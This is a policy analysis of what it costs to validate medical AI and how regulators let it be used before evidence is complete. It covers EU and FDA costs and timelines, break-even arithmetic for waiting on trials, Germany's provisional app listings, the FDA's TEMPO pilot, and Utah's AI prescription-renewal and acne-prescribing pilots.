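
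The queue for certification under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is long. *Survey Results from Team Notified Body on the MDR and IVDR* counted 25,978 MDR applications to Team-NB's members and 13,953 certificates by the end of 2025. Refusals account for little of the difference. The *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices* recorded only 650 rejections among 28,489 applications by February 2025, most often because the application was incomplete.

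The regulation on notified bodies that the Commission adopted in May 2026 sets maximum times. I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update* lists 30 days to review the application and sign a contract, 120 for the audit, 90 for the technical file and 20 for the decision. The audit, file review and decision limits add up to about seven and a half months. At 42% of the total, the notified body's own share of a process that takes 13 to 18 months is already five and a half to seven and a half months. If the limits count only the notified body's own time, they will mainly speed up the slowest bodies.

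Notified bodies charge by the hour. MedDeviceGuide's *How Much Does CE Marking Cost for Medical Devices* cites a consultancy's averages of €325 an hour for audits and €317 an hour for reviewing technical files, plus €1,540 to apply and €1,160 for the certificate. At these rates, a first certificate would cost about €54,000 if it took 60 hours of auditing and 100 hours of file review. Notified bodies must now warn a manufacturer if the cost will exceed their estimate by more than 10%, according to Mondaq's *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments*.

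### What experts' time costs: a measured example

Most validation needs experts to decide the right answer. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) records how long this took for Hyperscribe, software that turns a recorded consultation into entries in a patient's record. Twenty clinicians wrote scoring rubrics for its notes. For each case, a clinician chose the best and worst of three to five notes and listed what a good note should contain. The rubric counted as valid only if an AI grader using it scored the best note above the worst in every combination of three runs.

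Clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing rubrics and produced 3,108 that were accepted, or one every 17.7 minutes. At $100 an hour, each accepted rubric cost about $29.50. The finished benchmark used only 1,646 of them, two for each of 823 cases, so the clinicians' time came to about $112 per case, or $279 at a specialist's rate of $250 an hour. These figures exclude the cost of collecting the cases and removing patients' names. However, the company could reuse the rubrics, and it tested seven versions of the software without asking the clinicians to write any more.

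A language model wrote rubrics for the same cases at about two cents each. The model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's ranking of the notes less well than two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other for the first four versions of the software, and as well or slightly better for the last three. This was partly because the clinicians' rubrics had begun to agree less, since most notes were now good and differed little. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the study. Cheap rubrics are useful for checking every update, but agreement on which note is better doesn't establish that the model would detect a dangerous one.

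### Two illustrative budgets

The budgets below are for two hypothetical products. One is the chest X-ray software that flags a suspected collapsed lung, cleared through 510(k) after testing on stored cases. The other diagnoses a disease without a clinician's interpretation and needs a De Novo request and a prospective study the size of IDx-DR's, with 900 patients at ten sites. Every price, rate and number of hours is an assumption except the FDA's fees, which are official figures.

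| Item | Flagging tool | Autonomous tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 stored cases at $50 each, and contracts with three hospitals at $25,000 each | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| Labelling by three specialists, 3 minutes per case each, at $250 an hour | $37,500 | $37,500 |
| Design, statistics and report for the stored-case test | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Prospective study: 900 patients at $1,500 each and ten sites at $50,000 each | None | $1,850,000 |
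| Grading of the study's reference tests by three specialists, 10 minutes per patient each | None | $112,500 |
| Outside contractor to run the study and hold the results | None | $750,000 |
| Quality system | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Preparing the application | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| FDA application and one year's registration (official) | $42,438 | $204,805 |
| **Total** | **about $555,000** | **about $3.6 million** |

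These totals exclude the cost of building the software, selling it and monitoring it afterwards, and they could easily be wrong by half. The autonomous tool's budget depends most on the cost per patient, and doubling that to $3,000 would raise the total to about $5 million. To claim that the flagging tool also improves radiologists' readings, its maker would need a reader study. A study as large as BoneView's, in which 24 readers each judged 480 cases twice, would take 768 hours at an assumed two minutes per reading and cost $192,000 in readers' time.

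A trial of patient outcomes costs far more. The breast-screening trial of 352,000 women described earlier would cost $17.6 million even at an assumed $50 per woman.

The timelines are also assumptions, except that the recruitment period matches IDx-DR's and the review times are the FDA averages given above.

| Stage | Flagging tool | Autonomous tool |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting stored cases | 4 months | 4 months |
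| Labelling and testing | 3 months | 3 months |
| Setting up the prospective study | None | 6 months |
| Recruiting patients | None | 7 months |
| Grading and analysis | None | 3 months |
| Preparing the application | 2 months | 2 months |
| FDA review, including the company's answers | 5 months | 9 months |
| **Total** | **14 months** | **34 months** |

Producing the evidence takes half of the flagging tool's 14 months and about two-thirds of the autonomous tool's 34. The FDA has the file for only about two and a half months for the flagging tool and four and a half for the autonomous tool. If its reviewers worked twice as fast, the autonomous tool would reach patients about two months sooner.

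Hospitals also pay to test and monitor the software themselves. If a local acceptance test took 400 hours of analysts' time at $100 an hour and 100 hours of clinicians' time at $250, it would cost $65,000. Ten hours a week of monitoring by an analyst would add $52,000 a year. Responding to the software's alerts can cost more than either. In the sepsis example from Mass General Brigham, the lower alert threshold required 25 more hours of nursing time a day across the nine hospitals than the higher one. At an assumed $60 an hour, that is about $550,000 a year.

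### When waiting for a trial pays

If a tool works, delaying it also allows harms that it would have prevented. Suppose hospitals would use a tool on 100,000 patients a year, with a 90% chance that it prevents one serious harm per 1,000 patients (100 a year) and a 10% chance that it causes two per 1,000 (200 a year). Using it immediately would prevent a net 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70 harms a year on average.

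Suppose the hospitals wait a year for a trial that reveals which case is true. During that year, they miss the chance to prevent those 70 harms. From then on they use the tool only if it helps, which prevents 0.9 × 100 = 90 harms a year on average, 20 more than without the trial. The trial therefore makes up for the delay after 70/20 = 3.5 further years of use, though this figure is very sensitive to the odds that the tool helps.

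| Chance that the tool helps | Harms prevented per year with immediate use | Harms prevented per year after a trial | Further years of use to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85 | 95 | 8.5 |
| 90% | 70 | 90 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 40 | 80 | 1 |
| 70% | 10 | 70 | 0.2 |
| 60% | −20 | 60 | 0 |

If the tool has a 60% chance of helping, immediate use is expected to cause 20 more harms a year than it prevents, so waiting is better from the first day. Immediate use is worthwhile only if the chance that the tool helps is at least two-thirds. Nobody knows this chance precisely for a real product, but stored-case tests and silent trials can improve the estimate cheaply before anyone decides whether to wait.

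The calculation leaves out several things that could change the result. If the trial included all 100,000 patients and gave half of them the tool, the hospitals would forgo only 35 prevented harms. At 90 to 10, the trial would then break even after 1.75 years. Authorising products in stages could similarly reduce the loss.

Hospitals might also discover without a trial that a tool is harmful. If routine monitoring revealed the harm after two years, immediate use would be better at 90 to 10, because the trial would forgo 70 prevented harms to avoid 20. But harm on this scale is hard to detect. If 10 in 1,000 patients normally suffer the harm, a hospital with 5,000 patients a year expects 50 cases. A harmful tool would raise that to 60, which is within normal year-to-year variation.

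How hospitals interpret a trial matters as much as running it. With the same normal rate of 10 harms per 1,000 patients and 50,000 patients in each group, a tool that prevents one harm per 1,000 has only a 37% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit. If hospitals rejected every tool that failed this test, they would prevent about 33 harms a year after the trial, compared with 70 if they used the tool untested. If they instead chose whichever of the two possibilities better fitted the results, they would be right about 99% of the time. Requiring a statistically significant benefit can therefore do more harm than good when a tool is already likely to help and the trial is mainly meant to rule out a dangerous one.

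### Models that change every year

Three and a half years is longer than many AI models stay in use. If a company replaces its model every year and the trial's result applies only to the version tested, that version is obsolete by the time the trial ends. At odds of 90 to 10, the hospitals would then have missed the chance to prevent 70 harms without getting a result they could use. At 60 to 40, they shouldn't use an untested version, but even if a new trial started every year, each version would be replaced before its trial ended. They would need cheaper evidence that improved the odds, or a product that changed less often.

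A trial is worth much more if its result still applies to later versions of the product. Suppose each yearly update has a 20% chance of changing the product so much that the result no longer applies. At 90 to 10, the trial then prevents an extra 20 harms in the first year after it ends, 16 in the second and about 13 in the third, and the total passes the break-even point of 70 in the sixth year. If the chance is 30%, the total never exceeds 67, so the trial never breaks even.

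Companies can improve these odds by keeping the intended use and workflow the same and comparing each new version with the old one on stored cases, as researchers did for the program in the MASAI breast-screening trial. Such a comparison costs little and can keep an expensive trial relevant for years. Companies and health services could also design trials to test a way of working, such as one radiologist reading low-risk mammograms with AI, since that may change more slowly than the software.

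### Who pays and who gains

A company that runs a trial pays the whole cost, but its competitors share the benefit. Under the 510(k) route, a competitor can use the tested product as its predicate and reach the market with a product tested only on stored cases. Doctors may then assume that the trial's result applies to both products. The EU limits this for class III devices by requiring a contract between the competitors.

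*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* suggests that faster reviews and lower evidence requirements probably lead manufacturers to choose the 510(k) pathway. Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues also attribute the lack of rigorous testing to financial incentives and the difficulty of organising trials at several centres.

A trial can also reduce a company's sales. Suppose it has a 60% chance of succeeding and raising sales by 30%, and a 40% chance of failing and halving them. The expected change is 0.6 × 30% − 0.4 × 50%, a fall of 2%, before the company has paid for the trial. The sales figures are invented, but the chance of failure is realistic, since two-fifths of the AI tools in the reviews that McCradden and colleagues cite did not prove superior to standard care. A company that is already selling its product may reasonably decide not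 to run a trial.

Insurers could change this by paying more for products with better evidence, because a company earns nothing extra from running a trial if they pay the same for every cleared product. Medicare instead increased its payment for mammography software before the large studies in ordinary clinics. The FDA's proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 would make permanent a programme that lets some companies consult the agency and Medicare's administrators together while designing a study. One study could then support both authorisation and payment, if Medicare says early enough what evidence it wants.

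Large buyers can also give companies a reason to do validation research, as England's NICE did when it declined to recommend AI for stroke scans without more research. A single hospital has much less influence. If it asks for a trial, the company can sell to another hospital instead.

Small companies find validation hardest to afford. They submit 51% of 510(k)s and 81% of De Novo requests, according to the FDA. The small-business discount cuts the application fee by three-quarters but the total by only about 4% in either of the budgets above, because it doesn't reduce the cost of the studies or the quality system. A large company can spread the cost of its quality system over dozens of products and absorb the loss from a failed study, while a small one may have to raise all the money before its first sale.

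Hospitals that would use the software on fewer patients also pay more per patient to test it. A $65,000 acceptance test costs 65 cents per patient at a hospital that would use the software on 100,000 people a year, and $13 at one that would use it on 5,000. Poorer countries may lack both the analysts and the digital records needed to run the test. Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues warn that FDA clearance often allows companies to sell their products worldwide, so products can reach low- and middle-income countries without anyone testing them on local patients.

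### Whether these costs keep useful tools from patients

Manufacturers argue that the cost of regulation keeps good products from patients. MedTech Europe (2025) surveyed manufacturers in April and May 2024. Citeline's *Study* reports that the number of large device makers choosing the EU for their first launch had fallen by 33%, and the number of small and medium-sized ones by 19%. RAPS's *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* describes a study for the Commission, which found that more than half of the EU's device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the rules. MedTech Europe also blames delays in access on the shortage of notified-body capacity.

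The complaint is also made in the United States. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes a petition arguing that manufacturers often offer only part of a product there because they seek clearance for a few narrow tasks.

These figures are good evidence that the rules affect what companies sell and where, but weaker evidence that patients lose out, because they don't show whether the missing products worked. They also cover devices of every kind. Much of the burden comes from paperwork, queues and unpredictable decisions, which governments could reduce without asking for less clinical evidence. Still, the waiting calculation supports the manufacturers when a product very probably helps and will soon be replaced, because a long delay can then do more harm than the trial prevents.

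But skipping validation leaves hospitals and patients to pay later for false alarms, unnecessary biopsies and software that brings no benefit. Mammography software was costing the US health system more than $400 million a year by the time researchers found that it brought no measurable gain in ordinary screening. One year of that spending would have paid for more than 20 trials at the $17.6 million assumed above.

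Leaving the testing to hospitals also duplicates work. If 500 hospitals each spend $65,000 checking the same product, the total is $32.5 million, about nine times the autonomous tool's whole budget. Each hospital would still need some local testing after a good central study, since patients and equipment differ, but the test could be smaller if the hospital already knew the product worked elsewhere. A product that failed the central study would also never reach the other hospitals.

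## Allowing use before the evidence is complete

When a product probably helps patients, withholding it until there is proof will probably leave some of them worse off. A regulator can reduce this harm by letting some patients use the product while the company finishes its studies. The regulator permits use on partial evidence, limits who may use the product and for what, and requires the company to collect data. It later confirms or withdraws the permission.

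Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval program has let companies sell some drugs based on a surrogate result if they then run a trial to confirm the benefit. In 2011 the agency approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, on these terms. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the maker resisted withdrawing it, and the drug kept its approval until April 2023.

A scheme that allows use before the evidence is complete protects patients only if someone can detect harm, patients and hospitals can stop using the product, and someone has a duty to stop it.

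Harm is hard to detect when it also happens without the product. People who take the blood thinner apixaban sometimes bleed badly even with proper care, so a few extra cases caused by careless prescribing would not stand out.

A patient can easily stop using a cream, but when software mistakes a melanoma for something harmless, a year's delay in treatment can't be undone. Hospitals can also come to depend on a product. For example, a screening service that has let half its radiologists go can't return to double reading within a month.

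A power to stop a product is also a weaker safeguard than a duty to stop it. Officials who allowed the product may be reluctant to admit a mistake, and the company will ask for more time. Permission that expires unless the company proves the product should stay in use avoids much of this problem.

### Germany's prescription apps

Germany has the longest experience with such a scheme for software. Since 2020, its doctors have been able to prescribe health apps for conditions such as depression, tinnitus and back pain, and statutory health insurers pay for them. Most of these apps make little or no use of AI, but their makers face the same question of how much to prove before patients use them.

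The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices has three months to decide whether to list an app. If the maker has already shown a benefit in a comparative study, the listing is permanent. A maker with only preliminary data and a plan for a proper study can get a provisional listing for a year, which the institute can extend by up to another year. If the study fails to show a benefit, the app comes off the list.

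By the end of 2024 the institute had listed 68 apps, according to the national association of health insurers. Only 12 had shown a benefit when first listed, and the other 56 were provisional. By a rough estimate, the institute had since confirmed half of those 56, one in six had left the list, and the rest were still collecting data.

Some apps leave the list, so the deadline has some effect. The confirmations are harder to interpret because makers often compared their app with a waiting list or usual care. Patients in these studies know whether they have the app, so expectation may explain part of the improvement, as with the therapy chatbot Therabot.

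Germany limits the risk by making only the payment provisional. Every app must already have a CE mark, and class IIb apps can't get a provisional listing. Insurers therefore bear the main cost of a wrong decision. For the first year, they pay a price set by the maker, often about twice what the two sides later negotiate.

### TEMPO

The FDA has gone further than Germany, because its pilot admits products that no regulator has authorised for the use in question. The pilot, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), began accepting companies' statements of interest in January 2026. It depends on ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that started in July 2026. ACCESS pays care providers regularly for managing a patient's chronic condition and rewards measurable improvement. The FDA uses enforcement discretion to let selected companies supply these providers without authorisation.

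FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* sets out who is eligible. The company must be based in the United States, so that the agency can inspect it and its records. The device must be close to ready for use, must accompany outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician, and must not have the potential for serious risk to patients. It must also aim to improve outcomes in one of four areas:

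- early risk factors, such as high blood pressure, obesity or prediabetes
- diabetes, chronic kidney disease or cardiovascular disease caused by clogged arteries
- chronic musculoskeletal pain
- depression or anxiety

The FDA plans to select up to about ten companies in each area, or up to 40 in total by the calculation in Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. The agency asks candidates for evidence that the device is adequately safe and can reasonably be expected to help. Candidates also propose performance goals, a statistical analysis plan, a risk reduction plan, and a date for applying for authorisation. During the pilot, participants report adverse events and new risks at agreed intervals, such as every six months. A company still needs authorisation before offering the device for the same use outside ACCESS.

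On 22 July 2026 the FDA named the first participant in its TEMPO pilot, Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors. Dexcom's Glucose Health Program gives patients and their clinicians glucose data, tailored guidance and what the company calls AI insights. It is meant to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, and it may help people with prediabetes lower their average blood sugar. The FDA states in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the program is effective for these uses.

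The pilot's data may not settle that question either, because the FDA's published criteria don't mention a control group. Patients often join a programme when a measurement is unusually bad, and the next measurement tends to be better even without treatment. Suppose patients' usual blood pressures average 140 with a standard deviation of 12, and single readings vary around each patient's usual level with a standard deviation of 9. Untreated patients whose first reading was 160 will then average about 153 on the second, a fall of seven points. A company could report that fall as an improvement even if its device did nothing.

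### Britain's proposal for staged authorisation

Britain does not yet have a scheme for authorising medical AI in stages, but the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) recommended one in its report of 10 September. The commission, which the government set up to advise on future rules, reasoned that regulation has to evolve alongside the technology. A single decision before sale suits a product that stays the same, but medical AI often changes. The government said that a cross-government response would follow.

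Under staged authorisation, a new stroke alert might go first to five hospitals that agree to record every missed blockage, then to 50, and then to the whole country. Deciding whether to expand is difficult because, if the first five hospitals are keen volunteers with good computer systems, the product may do worse in the next 45. The AI stethoscope might have had the same problem if its trial had included only the practices that used it most.

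NICE, which assesses health technologies for England, already allows some authorised products to be used before the evidence is complete. In January 2025 it said that the health service could use four AI programs that look for fractures on X-rays, including BoneView, while hospitals gathered more evidence. A clinician still examines every X-ray and can catch a program's mistake before it affects the diagnosis.

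### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has allowed AI to make a decision that state law reserves for licensed clinicians. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule consents. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the relief lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice.

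In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI answers health questions online. The office has published the text as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Doctronic's AI may renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the system checks a database for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug is still working. It passes complicated cases to a physician. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

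Oversight loosens in phases. Under the original terms, a physician approved every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy, and reviewed every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Physicians would then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. If the AI approved ten unsafe renewals in a month, physicians checking 5% would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing none of them.

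The company's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone, in which its treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time. The study tested a different intended use. Being able to suggest treatment for a new sore throat is little evidence that a system can judge whether someone should stay on a heart drug they have taken for years.

The original list included flecainide, which killed patients in the CAST trial. The state later removed it, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. It also raised the requirement for moving to the second phase from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 for each group of drugs. This is an improvement because 250 renewals mostly for cholesterol and blood pressure would provide almost no evidence about blood thinners, which are also on the list.

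In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately and complained that it had learned about the pilot only after it went live. The board argued that every refill is a clinical decision, and that without a proper reassessment patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, that the AI had to ask the questions the board considered essential, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot at any time. Their reply addressed the board's worry about the first phase but not about the last, in which a physician would see only a sample of renewals. Doctronic noted in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with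 the patient. If that is usual care, the AI's questions could be an improvement, but nobody has compared the two.

Others were more favourable. In Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, said the pilot had meaningful safeguards. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists Mello among the state's advisers.

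After about three months of use, the office had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. According to the slides, physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and the AI generally erred towards caution. But a physician was still approving each renewal, so the lack of reported incidents reflects the combined work of the AI and the physician. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most outcome measures for later phases.

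Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), notes that a state can waive only its own rules. If the software is a medical device, it may still need FDA authorisation, and the FDA could later decide to intervene.

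### What 600 acne patients can show

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Adults pay $4.99 for a subscription, answer health questions and upload photos of their face. The AI chooses from a short list of creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

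Acne suits this kind of experiment because the patient can see whether the treatment is working, and the usual side effects, irritation and dryness, stop when the patient stops using the cream. The office also requires the company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which physicians must again approve every prescription. Unlike a general power to cancel, this rule obliges someone to step in.

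For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve each prescription before it goes out, according to the office. For roughly the next 500, physicians review prescriptions after they go out, KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports. For later patients, they check only a sample.

If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the AI could still be making some. Suppose it makes an error in a share p of cases. The chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

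p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a test finds no errors, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than 3 divided by the number of cases tested. The last column of the table shows how many errors that maximum rate would produce if 50,000 people later used the product.

| Cases without an error | Highest error rate still plausible | Errors among 50,000 users at that rate |
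|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 300 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 250 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

A limit of 0.5% may be acceptable for a slightly wrong choice of cream, but it is far too loose for a rare, serious harm. If one patient in 10,000 had a dangerous reaction, or a skin cancer that the AI took for acne, a group of 600 patients would have only about a 6% chance of including even one such case. A 95% chance of seeing one would require 30,000 patients.

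The rule of three also understates how often the AI could make the most serious mistakes, because only some patients give it a chance to make them. Perhaps five of the first 100 applicants are pregnant or have some other reason to be refused. If the AI stops all five, the result is still compatible with a 45% miss rate. Among 600 applicants there would be about 30 such people, and stopping all of them would rule out only a miss rate above roughly 10%. The reviewing physicians may not help much, because they can't see an unmentioned pregnancy in the photographs either.

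To reach the second stage, the AI must also agree with physicians in at least 95% of cases and miss no reason for refusal. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases. If the state judged agreement from 100 patients alone, a program with a true rate of 96% would miss the threshold about one time in five, and one with a true rate of 93% would meet it nearly three times in ten. The test would catch a bad program but couldn't reliably tell a good one from a mediocre one. Agreement also doesn't show that a treatment works, since physicians can agree with one that doesn't.

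Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases. If none of them involved a serious error, they would support a much lower upper limit on the serious error rate, about 0.03%, but only for errors that those tests could reveal.

### Accepting more uncertainty in exchange for monitoring

The FDA is considering whether to apply this approach more widely. In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, it asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if companies monitored their products more closely afterwards. The idea has some basis in law. Since 1997, Congress has required the agency to consider, when deciding on premarket approval, whether controls after sale could reduce the effectiveness data it needs beforehand.

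The best argument for allowing use before the evidence is complete is that monitoring measures the version patients are using now, whereas a study before sale measures one version at one time. Monitoring can also reveal harms too rare for any affordable study to detect. If a reaction affects one in 10,000 patients, about 100 of a product's million users will have it, but a study of 1,000 patients will probably find no cases.

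But those 100 cases help only if people report them and someone connects them. In 1986, US congressional investigators found that hospitals reported less than 1% of device problems to the FDA. Reporting rules have tightened since then, but software errors are harder to notice. A broken pump is obvious, but a patient wrongly reassured by a chatbot may never learn that the advice was wrong. If one case in 20 reached the company, it would have five reports from different hospitals, each of which could plausibly be explained by something other than the software.

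Products are also hard to remove once people rely on them. US radiologists kept using mammography software for years after the first large study cast doubt on it. A company already selling its product also has little reason to hurry a study that could end its sales.

Monitoring after deployment can reasonably replace some but not all premarket evidence. It works for errors that are frequent, visible within days and easy to reverse, such as a badly chosen acne cream. It works poorly for missed cancers, which may take years to appear, and for mistakes that could kill. It also provides little evidence of benefit without a comparison group.

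A limited release is a good opportunity to get that comparison, since not everyone can have the product at once anyway. Utah could have assigned acne patients at random to the AI or to a physician by video. If about 60% improve with either, ruling out that the AI is more than ten percentage points worse takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.10² ≈ 376 patients per group

That is about 750 people, not many more than the 600 in the pilot's first two stages. The office's director told KSL that the company's reports include the number of patients served and any outcomes observed. Without a comparison group, no one can tell from those reports whether patients would have done as well with a physician.

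### Consent and ethical review

People who use a product during these pilots are helping to test it, even if the pilot isn't called research. When a company studies an unauthorised device in the United States, FDA rules normally require informed consent and approval by an independent ethics board. Under TEMPO, the FDA may agree not to enforce either requirement. ACCESS providers must still obtain enhanced consent from patients before using a TEMPO device, according to Manatt.

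In Utah, Doctronic must tell patients before a renewal that they are dealing with generative AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain. Patients must agree to take part, and they can ask for a human physician at any point. They keep their right to sue, and the company must carry insurance or be able to pay claims itself. However, the agreement's listed disclosures don't include that the state has suspended a licensing rule, or that nobody yet knows whether the AI's renewals are as safe as a physician's, so a patient could accept every disclosure and still think the service was established.

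Consent also depends on having an alternative. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal. The AI may well be the better choice for someone who would otherwise run out of blood pressure tablets, but that person can't easily refuse it.

An ethics board asks whether a study can answer its question, whether the possible knowledge justifies the risk, and who will stop the study if patients come to harm. Individual consent can't settle these questions. Utah has clinicians, advisers and now a working group of its medical board to review proposals, and they can judge whether a drug belongs on the list. But the office that runs the pilots also has a mandate to foster innovation, and it had about 40 more proposals waiting, so an independent board would be a useful check.

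Consent and independent review are still necessary when no regulator has yet judged whether a product works, even though companies can fairly say that patients get less protection with cleared products. When a hospital runs a scan through cleared software, it rarely tells the patient, even if the software's public record contains no clinical study. Utah's patients at least know that they are dealing with AI, and the state publishes the terms. That is a good reason to tell patients more about cleared products too.
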